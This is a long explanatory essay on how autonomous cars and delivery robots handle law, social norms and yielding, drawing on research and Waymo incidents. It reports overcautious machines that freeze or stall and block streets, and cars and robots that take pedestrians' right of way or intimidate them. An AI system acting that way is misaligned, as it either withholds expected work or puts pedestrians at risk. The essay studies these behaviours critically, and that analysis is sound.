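An operator that is happy to pay fines will not choose to rank legality above profit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that advanced AI agents should therefore refuse illegal actions even when these serve the people they work for. Its reasoning starts from the law on human agents. A chauffeur whose employer tells him to drive through a red light still has his own duty to stop, and he is accountable if he doesn't. This prevents employers from profiting by having their agents harm others. That protection disappears if an AI planner with no such duty replaces the chauffeur.

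The idea is older than the current generation of AI agents. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) cites an earlier version by O'Keefe from 2022 and a 2023 proposal by Nay that AI should be aligned with democratically endorsed law. Law is attractive when several companies share a street because it already applies to all of them and comes from a public process in which people who are not their customers can vote.

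However, laws can conflict with each other and with safety. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway where the limit is 65 mph but most people drive at 80. A car that keeps to the limit may increase the risk of a crash, and so may a car that keeps up with the traffic. Many laws are also vague. "Reasonable care" has no numerical definition, and RSS is only one company's interpretation of it. Legislators also wrote traffic laws with human discretion in mind. They could expect drivers to cross a line to avoid a fallen branch, and police officers to overlook it. A car that never crosses a line may follow the law more strictly than anyone intended.

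Supporters can answer that human drivers face the same conflicts, and that a duty to refuse *clearly* illegal orders would still cover many important cases. The law also has some of the necessary flexibility. For example, an officer's signal can override a red light, and the defense of necessity can excuse some violations. These replies make the proposal more plausible but less simple, because an agent that may use such defenses needs something like the PAVE questions and can abuse them in the same ways.

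*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two further difficulties. Much of the law depends on concepts such as intent, which do not apply straightforwardly to software. Conduct that is harmless when people do it may also become harmful when machines do it faster and on a larger scale. A driver can legally circle the block to avoid paying for parking, and so can the thousands of cruising cars in Millard-Ball's simulation. Requiring the cars to follow the law would not stop them from circling, so legislators would have to change the law. Until they did, the operator could truthfully say that its whole fleet was obeying it.

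## Social norms and how machines learn them

A fleet of autonomous machines can obey every law and still annoy a whole neighborhood, because people on a street expect many things of each other that no law requires. For example, cutting in line at a food truck is rarely illegal, but most people don't do it because they follow a *social norm*. A machine can't learn such norms from a traffic code.

### Two expectations

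The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by what people expect of one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Someone who follows a norm believes that enough other people follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough of them think she should too (a *normative expectation*). They may also be ready to punish her if she doesn't. She prefers to comply only while she holds both beliefs, which separates norms from other regular behavior.

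| | Example | Why people do it | If everyone else stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Brushing one's teeth | It suits them | They would carry on |
| Convention | Keeping right on a sidewalk | It avoids collisions with others who keep right | They would switch to whatever others did |
| Law | Stopping at a red light | The state requires it and may fine them | The duty would remain |
| Social norm | Queuing | Others queue and would object if they didn't | Most would give up |

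The categories overlap. Keeping right on a road is both a convention and a law, and many people would also disapprove of a driver who didn't.

A convention serves the interest of each person who follows it, whereas following a norm usually requires a small sacrifice. Bicchieri argues that a norm turns a social dilemma into a coordination problem. In the game between the two robot firms, a firm whose rival waited earned 4 by pushing and 3 by waiting. Suppose customers resent a firm that pushes past a polite rival, and the lost goodwill reduces that firm's earnings by 2. Pushing past a firm that waits then earns only 2, so waiting is better. But against a firm that pushes, pushing still earns 1 and waiting earns nothing. Both firms may settle into waiting or into pushing, depending on what each expects of the other. This dependence on expectations makes norms fragile. If a large group of thieves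 moved into an honest community, people would eventually stop expecting honesty and have no reason to be honest themselves.

### Queues, conversations and waves

Queuing fits the definition. People in a line would gain by going to the front, but they stay in place because the others are waiting and would protest if they cut in.

A pedestrian who walks around two people talking may or may not be following a social norm. She is following one if she does it because she expects a frown for walking between them. If she would do it even in a city where everybody else walked between them, she is following a rule of her own. Her path is the same in both cases, so a robot that learns from recorded paths can't tell them apart. It may also miss the norm altogether, because unless its software detects that the two people are in conversation, the recordings show only that pedestrians sometimes take a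 detour.

A driver's wave at a four-way stop involves both a convention and norms. The wave means "you go first" by convention, like a sign in a sign language. Waving isn't a norm, because nobody has to make the offer. But keeping the offer is a norm, and a driver who waves someone on and then sets off herself will make people angry. In many places, raising a hand in thanks is also a norm. A robotaxi could recognize the wave perfectly and still break these norms.

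### Writing the norms down

Designers can start from written principles. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight, which grew out of a symposium of robotics researchers. A robot should be safe, avoid causing stress, make its intentions easy to understand, be polite, comply with social norms, anticipate what others will do, take the initiative when everyone is stuck, and adapt all of this to the context. The paper suggests treating the first seven as objectives that the planner pursues alongside its task, with weights that depend on the context. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than usual.

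These principles give a designer a list of things to consider, but leave many details to be worked out. "Comply with social norms," for example, doesn't specify the norms. The principles can also conflict with the space available. Francis and colleagues illustrate comfort with a robot that tries to stay at least 1.2 meters from people, but it can't keep that distance while passing someone who is walking down the middle of a two-meter sidewalk.

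*A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos et al., 2023) lists four properties of a socially aware robot. The robot puts people's safety first, minimizes disturbance to them, shows where it is going, and resolves conflicts in a social manner, compromising its own task if necessary. The survey treats the first two as the minimum and notes that most research covers only the first three because human intentions are hard to predict. A robot can therefore qualify as socially aware without the fourth property, which is the one the woman in the wheelchair needs.

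### Asking people

Researchers can also ask people what they want. For *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) showed 116 people in the US and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. About half imagined being pedestrians and the rest imagined being passengers.

In one sketch, the cart comes up behind a pedestrian who has other people on one side and pylons on the other. Most participants in the pedestrian's role said they would get out of its way, often explaining that they felt uneasy with the cart behind them or feared it would hit them. Most in the passenger's role wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrian, and eleven wrote that it shouldn't rely on people moving. The survey recorded why pedestrians would make room, but a camera in the mall would record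 only that they did, and a machine could learn from this that carts have priority.

When a pedestrian was crossing the cart's path, participants felt safer if the cart stopped or slowed down than if it steered around the person without slowing. When the cart went first, they felt safer if it signaled beforehand. They wanted it to stop completely for a child. They also tended to apply road rules indoors, and many wanted the cart on the left of a corridor because faster vehicles overtake on the left.

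Golchoubian and colleagues acknowledge that sketches are a poor substitute for a real cart coming up behind someone. The survey also asked what participants themselves preferred, while a norm depends on what people think *others* do and approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A survey of preferences would have found no norm against unmarried tenants, yet landlords might well have behaved as if there were one. To find the norms of a mall, researchers would also have to ask participants what they think most other people do there and what most others would resent.

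### Learning from disapproval

A machine could instead learn norms from the way people enforce them. Vinitsky and colleagues built simulated agents that do this. Any agent can "zap" another nearby, which freezes it for 25 time steps. A second zap soon afterwards costs it 10 points. The agents learn in four steps:

1. Whenever one agent has the chance to zap another, a public record stores what it saw just beforehand and whether it zapped. A zap counts as disapproval and anything else as approval.
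2. Each agent uses the record to train a *classifier*, a program that estimates the probability $\Psi$ that the group would disapprove of what the agent is seeing.
3. Each agent receives an extra reward $\Omega$ for punishing when the group would, and a penalty for punishing when it wouldn't.
4. Each agent learns by trial and error to maximize its points in the game plus this extra reward.

The extra reward is

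$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. Without being told which behavior is good, the agents learn to punish what the group punishes. They also learn to avoid that behavior because being zapped reduces their reward.

In one of the two test games, agents eat berries of three colors. Each color grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one color. But half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single color than groups without it, and earned more points even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the agents gained by using them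 differently. In the second game, where the group must choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, both zapping and total reward increased.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early and zapped agents that planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the group then enforced it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method might select harmful or deeply unfair norms in other games.

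The researchers also used the pollution game to test the design with parts removed. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than those with the public record. When the classifier kept learning throughout, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell, possibly because once punishment had eliminated a behavior, the classifier got no new examples of it and stopped classifying it as disapproved. To prevent this, the researchers froze the classifier partway through the main experiments. A robotaxi fleet with a frozen classifier would keep the norms it learned in training, even if the public's norms later changed.

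On roads, honks could replace the zaps. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine dashcams and microphones sending every honk to a shared database, from which cars could learn each city's customs, though many residents might object to the microphones. But a driver who stops for a pedestrian may get honked at from behind, which would teach the fleet that stopping is wrong. Silence could be even more misleading, because the method counts every unused chance to punish as approval. If the woman in the wheelchair backs out of the gap without complaining, her silence is recorded as approval of the robot.

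*Reading the Room* (2026) applies the idea of learning from enforcement to language models. It uses 48 arbitrary norms invented for the study, such as writing more than 400 words. A community enforces the norms, but the prompt does not state them. Because the norms are unlikely to appear in training data, a model that complies must have learned them from the community.

### Learning from people crossing a street

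A July 2026 study, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, looks for norms in how people behave when they meet. In a simple computer game, 96 participants took turns controlling a pedestrian or a car on crossing paths, and could change only their speed. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by speeding up or slowing down, and whoever crossed first gained 50. A collision reset both scores to zero and carried a further penalty of 100 points for the car and 150 for the pedestrian.

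The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 games between people and extracted three principles. The first is that both players should be able to tell early on how the encounter will end. They measured this with *entropy*,

$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the car goes first, and that they collide. If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.57. If they are 45%, 45% and 10%, it is about 1.37. In good games it fell quickly. The second principle is the rule of thumb that the two players' SVO angles should add up to about 90°. The third, "advantage awareness," is that the player with the advantage should go first. This usually means whoever is closer or faster, but the researchers also told cars to be somewhat more assertive than pedestrians because cars lose less in a collision.

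They put these principles into prompts for five language models. The comparison prompts gave no guidance, asked the model to infer the other player's intentions, or told it to prioritize avoiding collisions. Language models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions of one of the five, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each prompt. Another 24 people then played 72 games each against these networks. The table converts the reported differences in the two players' average combined score to a scale where the norms prompt scores 100.

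| Who played with the human | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Network with the three principles | 100 |
| Network told to avoid collisions first | 89 |
| Another human | 70 |
| Network told to infer intentions | 66 |
| Network with no guidance | just over 25 |

The principles nearly quadrupled the score, but a plain instruction to avoid collisions achieved about 85% of that improvement. A collision leaves the pair up to 400 points below a perfect game, so the ranking probably depends heavily on collision rates. In the earlier tests on recorded games, the cautious prompt made models hang back more than people do, while the principles mostly avoided this.

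Networks that only imitated human players did worse than the network with the principles. Imitating networks trained on only the best games did worse than those trained on all the games, probably because their training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start.

The study probably didn't find social norms in Bicchieri's sense, because the players could not express disapproval and didn't know whom they were playing. They shared something closer to a convention. Advantage awareness also depends on penalties that the researchers invented. On a real street, letting a car be pushier because the pedestrian has more to lose sounds like intimidation. The principle did break the tie when two copies of the same network met, but a rule that the pedestrian goes first would do that too.

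### Rules with no apparent point

A machine that learns norms will come across many that seem useless. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule *silly* if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with many dress codes. A rule against speeding is *important* in their terms, because obeying it makes others safer. They argue that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces the important ones.

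In their simulation, groups of 100 agents meet in pairs. In each encounter, somebody may break a rule at the expense of one agent, the victim, while the other is a bystander. The rule holds if the bystander is one of the agents that punish violations (a punisher). If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when it holds and loses 1 when it doesn't, but a silly rule makes no difference to the victim. Agents therefore benefit from staying in the group only if more than half its members are punishers, and they leave when they no longer expect to benefit.

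In one version of the simulation, 60% of agents are punishers, but a shock has left everyone unsure of this. Each agent's belief is equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so one encounter with a non-punisher lowers its estimate from 60% to 40% (1.2/3), which makes leaving attractive. In a settled group, where the belief is equivalent to having seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, the same encounter would lower the estimate only to 59%. If nine rules in ten are silly, an agent sees about nine harmless encounters for each one that can hurt it, so it can learn the true share of punishers with little harm to itself. About 75% of groups with that many silly rules survived 250 rounds, with an average of 50 members left. In groups with few silly rules, most members left. When only 40% of agents were punishers, so that the group was no longer worth belonging to, groups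 with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members.

The benefit disappears if silly rules reduce payoffs too much or if everyone already knows how many punishers there are. With 60% punishers, an agent gains an average of 0.1 per important encounter, counting the half in which it is the bystander. If punishers lose 0.02 in every encounter by showing that they will punish, and nine encounters in ten involve silly rules, they lose 0.2 for each important encounter, which is more than they gain. The simulation also assumes that punishers enforce silly and important rules alike. Someone who scolds people for cutting in line may still look away from an assault, in which case the scolding is weak evidence of whether anyone would help.

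*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), by Köster and colleagues, applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Silly rules helped these agents learn, perhaps partly because more rules give an agent more chances to learn how to enforce and comply.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people to judge how stable their norms are. They also recommend that a machine distinguish silly rules from important ones, so that it gives up the silly ones first when it can't follow them all. A machine that treats every rule it sees people enforce as equally important will compromise on all of them equally.

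### Are existing norms worth learning?

The distinction between important and silly rules also helps when a fleet moves to another city. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to differ between places only when there is a reason, while silly rules can differ without one. An operator could reasonably assume that people in the new city also don't want to be hit, but it should relearn how they queue.

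Local norms may also be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many norms persist despite being inefficient, unpopular or discriminatory. Everyone may privately dislike a norm but keep following it because they think the others approve. A machine trained on their behavior would copy the norm, and its compliance would give people further evidence that everyone accepts it.

Even a good norm may work badly when a machine follows it. Francis and colleagues suggest that a robot say "excuse me" when a narrow hallway forces it into someone's personal space. Between people, this works partly because guilt and embarrassment keep most of us from doing it all day. A recorded apology puts no such burden on the robot's operator, so the robot could use it at every encounter. Designers who want to preserve the norm would have to replace these feelings with another restraint, such as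 a penalty that rises each time the robot asks someone to move.

Machines that ignore a norm can weaken it among people. Suppose people waiting for an elevator will queue only if they believe at least 80% of those waiting do so. If delivery robots make up 30% of those waiting and enter as soon as the doors open, at most 70% queue, and the people may stop queuing. But people might consider only what other people do, in which case they would keep queuing.

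### When custom and fairness diverge

In a city where drivers rarely stop for people waiting at crosswalks, and everyone is used to it, there is a serious case for a robotaxi to do the same. People can anticipate a car that behaves like the others, and in the July 2026 study, games with uncertain outcomes were the ones that tended to end badly. If the robotaxi stops on a road with two lanes in each direction, a pedestrian may step out in front of it and into the path of a car in the next lane that doesn't stop. It is also questionable whether a company's engineers have the authority to change a city's driving norms.

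On the other hand, the custom exists because cars can hurt pedestrians but not the reverse, and pedestrians never agreed to it. Copying it across thousands of cars would entrench it. Norms are hard to change deliberately, but an operator can change how its whole fleet behaves with a software update. If enough cars began to stop, pedestrians would come to expect that, and other drivers might follow.

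*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers a position between these two. It treats rules as stored answers to questions about what people would agree to, or what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way. A machine can normally follow the rule and return to the underlying question when circumstances change. For example, a sign reserving a lane for emergency vehicles may no longer serve a purpose once the emergency is over. At the crosswalk, the machine would estimate what drivers and pedestrians would agree to. But an operator's software would be simulating both sides of the negotiation, and if the simulation starts from current practice, pedestrians have very little to bargain with.

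This approach relies on the machine's judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses the same choice in Anthropic's constitution for its language models, which says that clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate but can't anticipate every situation. In principle, judgment should cope better as norms change. But strangers on a street have only a second or two to work out what a machine will do, which is a reason to settle most of these questions in advance.

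Much of the conflict goes away if operators treat harmless conventions differently from customs that burden people. A robot should follow a harmless convention such as keeping right, since nobody gains if it doesn't. Where custom gives the robot an advantage over people, it can give up the advantage before anyone settles what fairness requires, because most of the burden of doing so falls on its operator and customers. So the delivery robot can back up for the wheelchair user even in a town where people usually make way for robots, provided it starts early enough for her to see what it is doing. This does not entitle it to correct other people's manners, for instance by blocking someone who has cut in line. On the road with two lanes, the robotaxi should still stop, but well short of the crosswalk, so that the pedestrian can see past it into the next lane.

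## Yielding, assertiveness and excessive caution

Whether yielding is considerate depends on who has to wait as a result. A robotaxi that gives way delays its operator and passenger, but it may also hold up the bus behind it. A delivery robot that stops dead in a crowd becomes another obstacle for people to walk around.

### The crosswalk game

At a crosswalk without a traffic light, a pedestrian and a driver play a version of chicken, because each would rather go first and neither wants a collision. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this game to driverless cars. Pedestrians today usually let cars go first even where they have the right of way, since they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A driverless car can't be drunk or distracted, and its designers program it to obey the law and avoid risk. A pedestrian who knows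 that the car will stop has no reason to wait, as long as the car can detect her and brake in time.

Suppose that stepping out is worth +1 to her if the car yields and −1,000 if it doesn't, and that waiting is worth 0. If the car yields with probability $p$, stepping out is worth

$$p - 1000\,(1 - p)$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. The probabilities in the table are invented.

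| Approaching car | Chance that it yields | Value of stepping out | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 99% | −9.01 | Wait |
| Driverless car | 99.99% | +0.90 | Cross |
| Unknown, in a city where nine cars in ten are driverless | 99.89% | −0.09 | Wait |

It is much too dangerous for a pedestrian to step out in front of a driver who would stop only 99 times in 100. Driverless cars therefore change pedestrians' behavior only if pedestrians can recognize them or hardly any human drivers are left.

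It isn't clear that pedestrians have begun to behave this way. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) classifies risky encounters by who gave way. Pedestrians did so in 46% of encounters with automated vehicles and 37% of those with human-driven ones, which the study interprets as greater wariness of automated vehicles. The breakdown by speed makes this doubtful, because when one party was fast and the other slow, pedestrians were slightly less likely to give way to automated vehicles. When the pedestrian was the faster party, they gave way to automated vehicles in 2.6% of cases and to human-driven ones in 2.9%. When the vehicle was faster, the figures were 73.6% and 77.5%. The overall difference may only mean that the automated vehicles were more often the faster party, or it may come from encounters in which both parties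 were fast or both were slow.

### What the city gains and loses

Pedestrian priority sounds tedious for passengers. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compared such a ride to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

A robotaxi that yields to pedestrians would often be giving them the priority they already have by law. In the data behind *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), human drivers at crossings without signals yielded 44% of the time on roads with a 30 mph limit and 25% of the time on roads with a 35 mph limit. They yielded in 75% of cases when an oncoming vehicle also yielded, but in only 3% when it didn't. If drivers were copying one another, a robotaxi that stopped might get the oncoming driver to stop as well. But the difference may instead arise because some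 crossings make drivers in both directions more likely to stop.

The losses grow quickly with the size of the crowd. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random, step straight out and spend 8 seconds crossing, and a car waits until the crosswalk is empty. If $\lambda$ pedestrians arrive per second, the car's average wait in seconds is

$$\frac{e^{8\lambda} - 1}{\lambda} - 8$$

The car waits about 2 seconds when one pedestrian arrives every 20 seconds, about 18 seconds when one arrives every 4 seconds, and about 99 seconds when one arrives every 2 seconds. If a bus carrying 40 people is stuck behind the car in the busiest case, its passengers lose 66 minutes in total. If newly arriving pedestrians instead held back during one 13-second period, long enough for the crosswalk to clear and both vehicles to pass, six or seven pedestrians would lose about 42 seconds in total and the bus passengers would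 lose about 5 minutes. Always yielding is therefore a poor way to look after everyone here, even though nobody on the crosswalk has done anything wrong.

A traffic light would create that pause without the car having to push anyone aside. In Millard-Ball (2016), *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, city planners could keep traffic fast by removing crosswalks, fencing in the sidewalks and punishing jaywalkers, or they could design streets around people on foot and move passenger drop-offs to the edge of busy districts. Slower cars might lead more people to walk or cycle. Fences would leave pedestrians worse off than they are today, while pedestrian streets could make trips harder for people who can't walk far. A city could make those trips easier by letting a few vehicles through.

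Millard-Ball also expects driverless cars to exploit each other's caution. A car can cut in front of another and rely on it to brake, so operators are tempted to take advantage of this, as pedestrians are, but they can't justify it by being physically vulnerable.

### Making the threat credible

A car could discourage people from stepping out in front of it by occasionally refusing to yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a mathematical version of this idea called Sequential Chicken. As the car and pedestrian approach each other, each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but is never certain to, so each has some reason to fear that the other will keep going.

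Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, a passenger could stop it instantly, and the volunteers had to take tiny steps. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments, but this doesn't show who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss. This pushed the results toward an even split.

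The model fitted the volunteers' behavior best when the penalty for a collision was equivalent to only three seconds of lost time. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers may have trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle, or that the penalty they were avoiding was partly the discomfort of a near miss. In either case, the estimate is weak evidence of how people treat real traffic.

The threat to drive on is hard to justify. With the payoffs in the crosswalk game, a car would need to drive on in only about one in 1,000 encounters to make a calculating pedestrian wait. But small children and people looking at their phones don't calculate. If a fleet met ten million pedestrians a year and one in 1,000 stepped out regardless, driving on once in every 1,000 encounters would cause ten collisions a year.

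Soni and Fox propose a milder threat, in which the vehicle intrudes on people's personal space instead of risking a collision. Camara and Fox note that driving a vehicle deliberately close to someone to scare them already signals that they should yield. The milder threat would injure fewer people, but it would still work by frightening them. In an extension of the model to unequal players that Soni and Fox describe, the stronger player yields less and wins more often. That may predict behavior well, but it gives a frail pedestrian no reason to accept the result.

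### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also get stuck when nobody is taking advantage of it. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the *freezing robot problem*: once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe. The robot stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists. (Soni and Fox use the same name for robots that stall because people have learned to push in front of them.)

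Some excessive caution comes from uncertainty about where people will move. Suppose a planner allows for each person to drift sideways by up to half a meter per second in either direction. After four seconds, each person could be anywhere in a band four meters wide, so a single pedestrian in the middle of a four-meter sidewalk rules out all of it.

Even perfect predictions of each person's path don't solve the problem if the planner treats those paths as fixed (Trautman, 2013, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*). Suppose three people, each half a meter wide, walk side by side and evenly spaced on a sidewalk three meters wide. They leave four gaps of about 37 centimeters, so the planner finds no way through for a robot 60 centimeters wide. But the people and the robot together need only 2.1 meters, so they could all fit if everyone moved over slightly.

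People get through crowds by making such adjustments for each other. Trautman and Krause therefore had the planner predict the robot's path jointly with everyone else's. The software samples many combinations of paths and gives more weight to those in which everyone keeps apart. The robot follows its own path from a likely combination and replans as people move. In the sidewalk example, the three people shift a little in the likely combinations, and the robot passes on one side.

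Trautman tested several robot planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. At nearly one person per square meter, the best joint planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution was therefore unsafe. In one run, a robot that expected no cooperation hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

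The planner relies on the students' willingness to step aside, which they can do easily. It needs to rely much less on the woman in the wheelchair, who can't change course as easily. Otherwise the robot will enter the gap because it predicts that she will yield, and she will be forced to do so. Nishimura and Yonetani add that a robot that makes people move too often can disrupt the flow of the whole crowd, until nobody has room to step aside.

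### Waymo at the crosswalk

Waymo's cars have drawn complaints about both too little caution and too much. In December 2024, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler described Waymos driving past after he had stepped onto a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that failed to stop, as Ionescu (2024) recounts in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*.

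Some Waymo cars cut Fowler off while he stood on a median halfway across a crosswalk. The road had a 35 mph speed limit, and many human drivers seemed to ignore the crosswalk too, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. No Waymo had hit Fowler or, at that point, anyone else walking in a San Francisco crosswalk. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* reports that Waymo admitted no violation but acknowledged room for improvement. Some of Fowler's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, and others thought they were too aggressive around schools.

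Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Without such a prediction, a car would stop for everyone chatting at the curb. But the prediction can be self-fulfilling. A careful pedestrian waits to see the car slow down before she crosses. If the car slows down only when it predicts that she will cross, it treats her waiting as evidence that she won't and drives on. She then stays at the curb, as predicted, although she had the right of way.

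In 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle rode in Waymo cars with William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting their behavior. The cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost reached the other side. Many human drivers do this, though it is technically against the rules. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told the newspaper that an assertive driver is more predictable and does what people expect. The local news site SFist, which had not seen the data, reported that Waymo claimed the more human behavior had also made its cars safer.

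That December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, who said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". For example, they now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick said this assertiveness was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars become disruptive.

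Marc Schreiber was walking to the gym and had just cleared the front of a Waymo when it started to accelerate. This startled him, and he preferred the cars when they followed traffic laws strictly. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, prefers the new style. She once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown. She now thinks they maneuver at least as well as an Uber driver, though she finds some of their passes very close.

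These two reactions are compatible. Going around the double-parked car saved Jeffries minutes and harmed nobody if the other lane was empty. Rolling toward Schreiber frightened him to save a passenger perhaps a second. Waymo could keep the first behavior and drop the second.

Passengers also disagree among themselves about cautious driving. Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, aged 19 to 29, for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. Overcautious driving was one of the main frustrations, but some users felt safer than with a human driver because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law. The study did not interview people outside the cars.

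### Crashes are not a measure of yielding

Waymo's crash record can't show whether its cars yield enough to pedestrians. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars had 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers would have had, based on data through March 2026. This is good evidence that the cars rarely hit people. But pedestrians who have learned to wait for the cars also avoid being hit, so a fleet could have an excellent record even if its cars routinely went first when it was the pedestrians' turn.

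The figure also combines miles from before and after the change in driving style. The independent crash study by Teoh and colleagues ends in 2024, so it can't show the effect of the change. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that, among the cities with enough data in that study, Waymo's advantage was smallest in San Francisco, with 35% fewer crashes, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix.

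A more useful measure would be the yielding rate, the share of encounters in which the car lets a pedestrian go when she has the right of way. Waymo does not appear to have published one, and it can't be calculated from Fowler's recordings without a count of the cars that did stop. Thirteen failures in 15 encounters would be very poor, but 13 in 100 would be far better than the human drivers in the 2025 data. Observers could count both outcomes for robotaxis and human drivers at the same crosswalks. They would also need to include cautious pedestrians who wait at the curb because the car doesn't slow down, since the car has failed to yield to them too.

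### When everyone stops at once

A few weeks after Bindley's article, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind.

Asking staff for help is a sensible precaution for a single car, and a short wait harms almost nobody. But if a fleet sends 60 requests a minute and the staff can answer only 40, 200 cars will be waiting after ten minutes. Some will be in the middle of intersections, where they can hold up ambulances as well as commuters. An operator that tests this precaution on one car at a time will not detect the problem.

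The blackout supports Ludwick's point that passive cars can be disruptive, but the stranded cars only needed to take their turn, so it is not evidence for every kind of assertiveness.

### Three meanings of "assertive"

Margines and Ludwick use "assertive" to describe a car that behaves predictably, one that claims its own legal turn, and one that takes someone else's. These behaviors affect other people in very different ways.

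Predictability is the easiest to defend, because the other party benefits from it. Suppose a car stops for 95% of pedestrians but brakes so late that nobody can tell what it will do. In the crosswalk game, stepping out is then worth about −49, so a pedestrian has to wait until the car has visibly stopped. If the car brakes early whenever it is going to stop, she can start crossing sooner in 95% of encounters, even though the car yields no more often. Predictability is still not enough by itself, since a car that never stopped would be perfectly predictable. Margines's version, which is to do what people expect of other drivers, has the same weakness on a road where few drivers stop.

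When an autonomous car has the right of way, for instance at a four-way stop, taking its turn is justifiable to the drivers who wait, because the same rule gives them their turns. Waving everyone else through might please them, but it delays the people behind the car and leaves the other drivers unsure what it will do. The right of way doesn't entitle the car to hit someone who is still in the road, though, and the car should wait longer for an old man who needs more time to cross.

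The Waymos at Fowler's crosswalk took someone else's turn. A rolling start also takes part of a pedestrian's turn, even if only the last moment. The operator could say that human drivers do the same, that the passenger was in a hurry or that nobody got hurt, but none of these gives the pedestrian a reason to accept the early start. The argument that passive cars disrupt traffic doesn't justify it either, because waiting one more second for her to reach the curb causes almost no disruption. An emergency could justify going first, and so could the pedestrian waving the car through, if she does so freely and not because it is already moving.

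Planners that minimize collective risk don't by themselves distinguish between a car taking its own turn and taking someone else's. A car can take another person's turn at very little risk to anybody if that person sees it coming and stops. The driving styles that Tesla owners select don't make the distinction either, because a single setting can make a car quicker to do both. An operator that wants only the defensible kinds of assertiveness has to make its planner account for whose turn it is, and record the occasions when someone else had to give up their turn.

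## Who makes room on the sidewalk

Most sidewalks have no lanes or signals, so it is often unclear who should go first. People usually each shift a little to one side. A delivery robot that never shifts can get all the room it needs without touching anyone, because everybody else will move.

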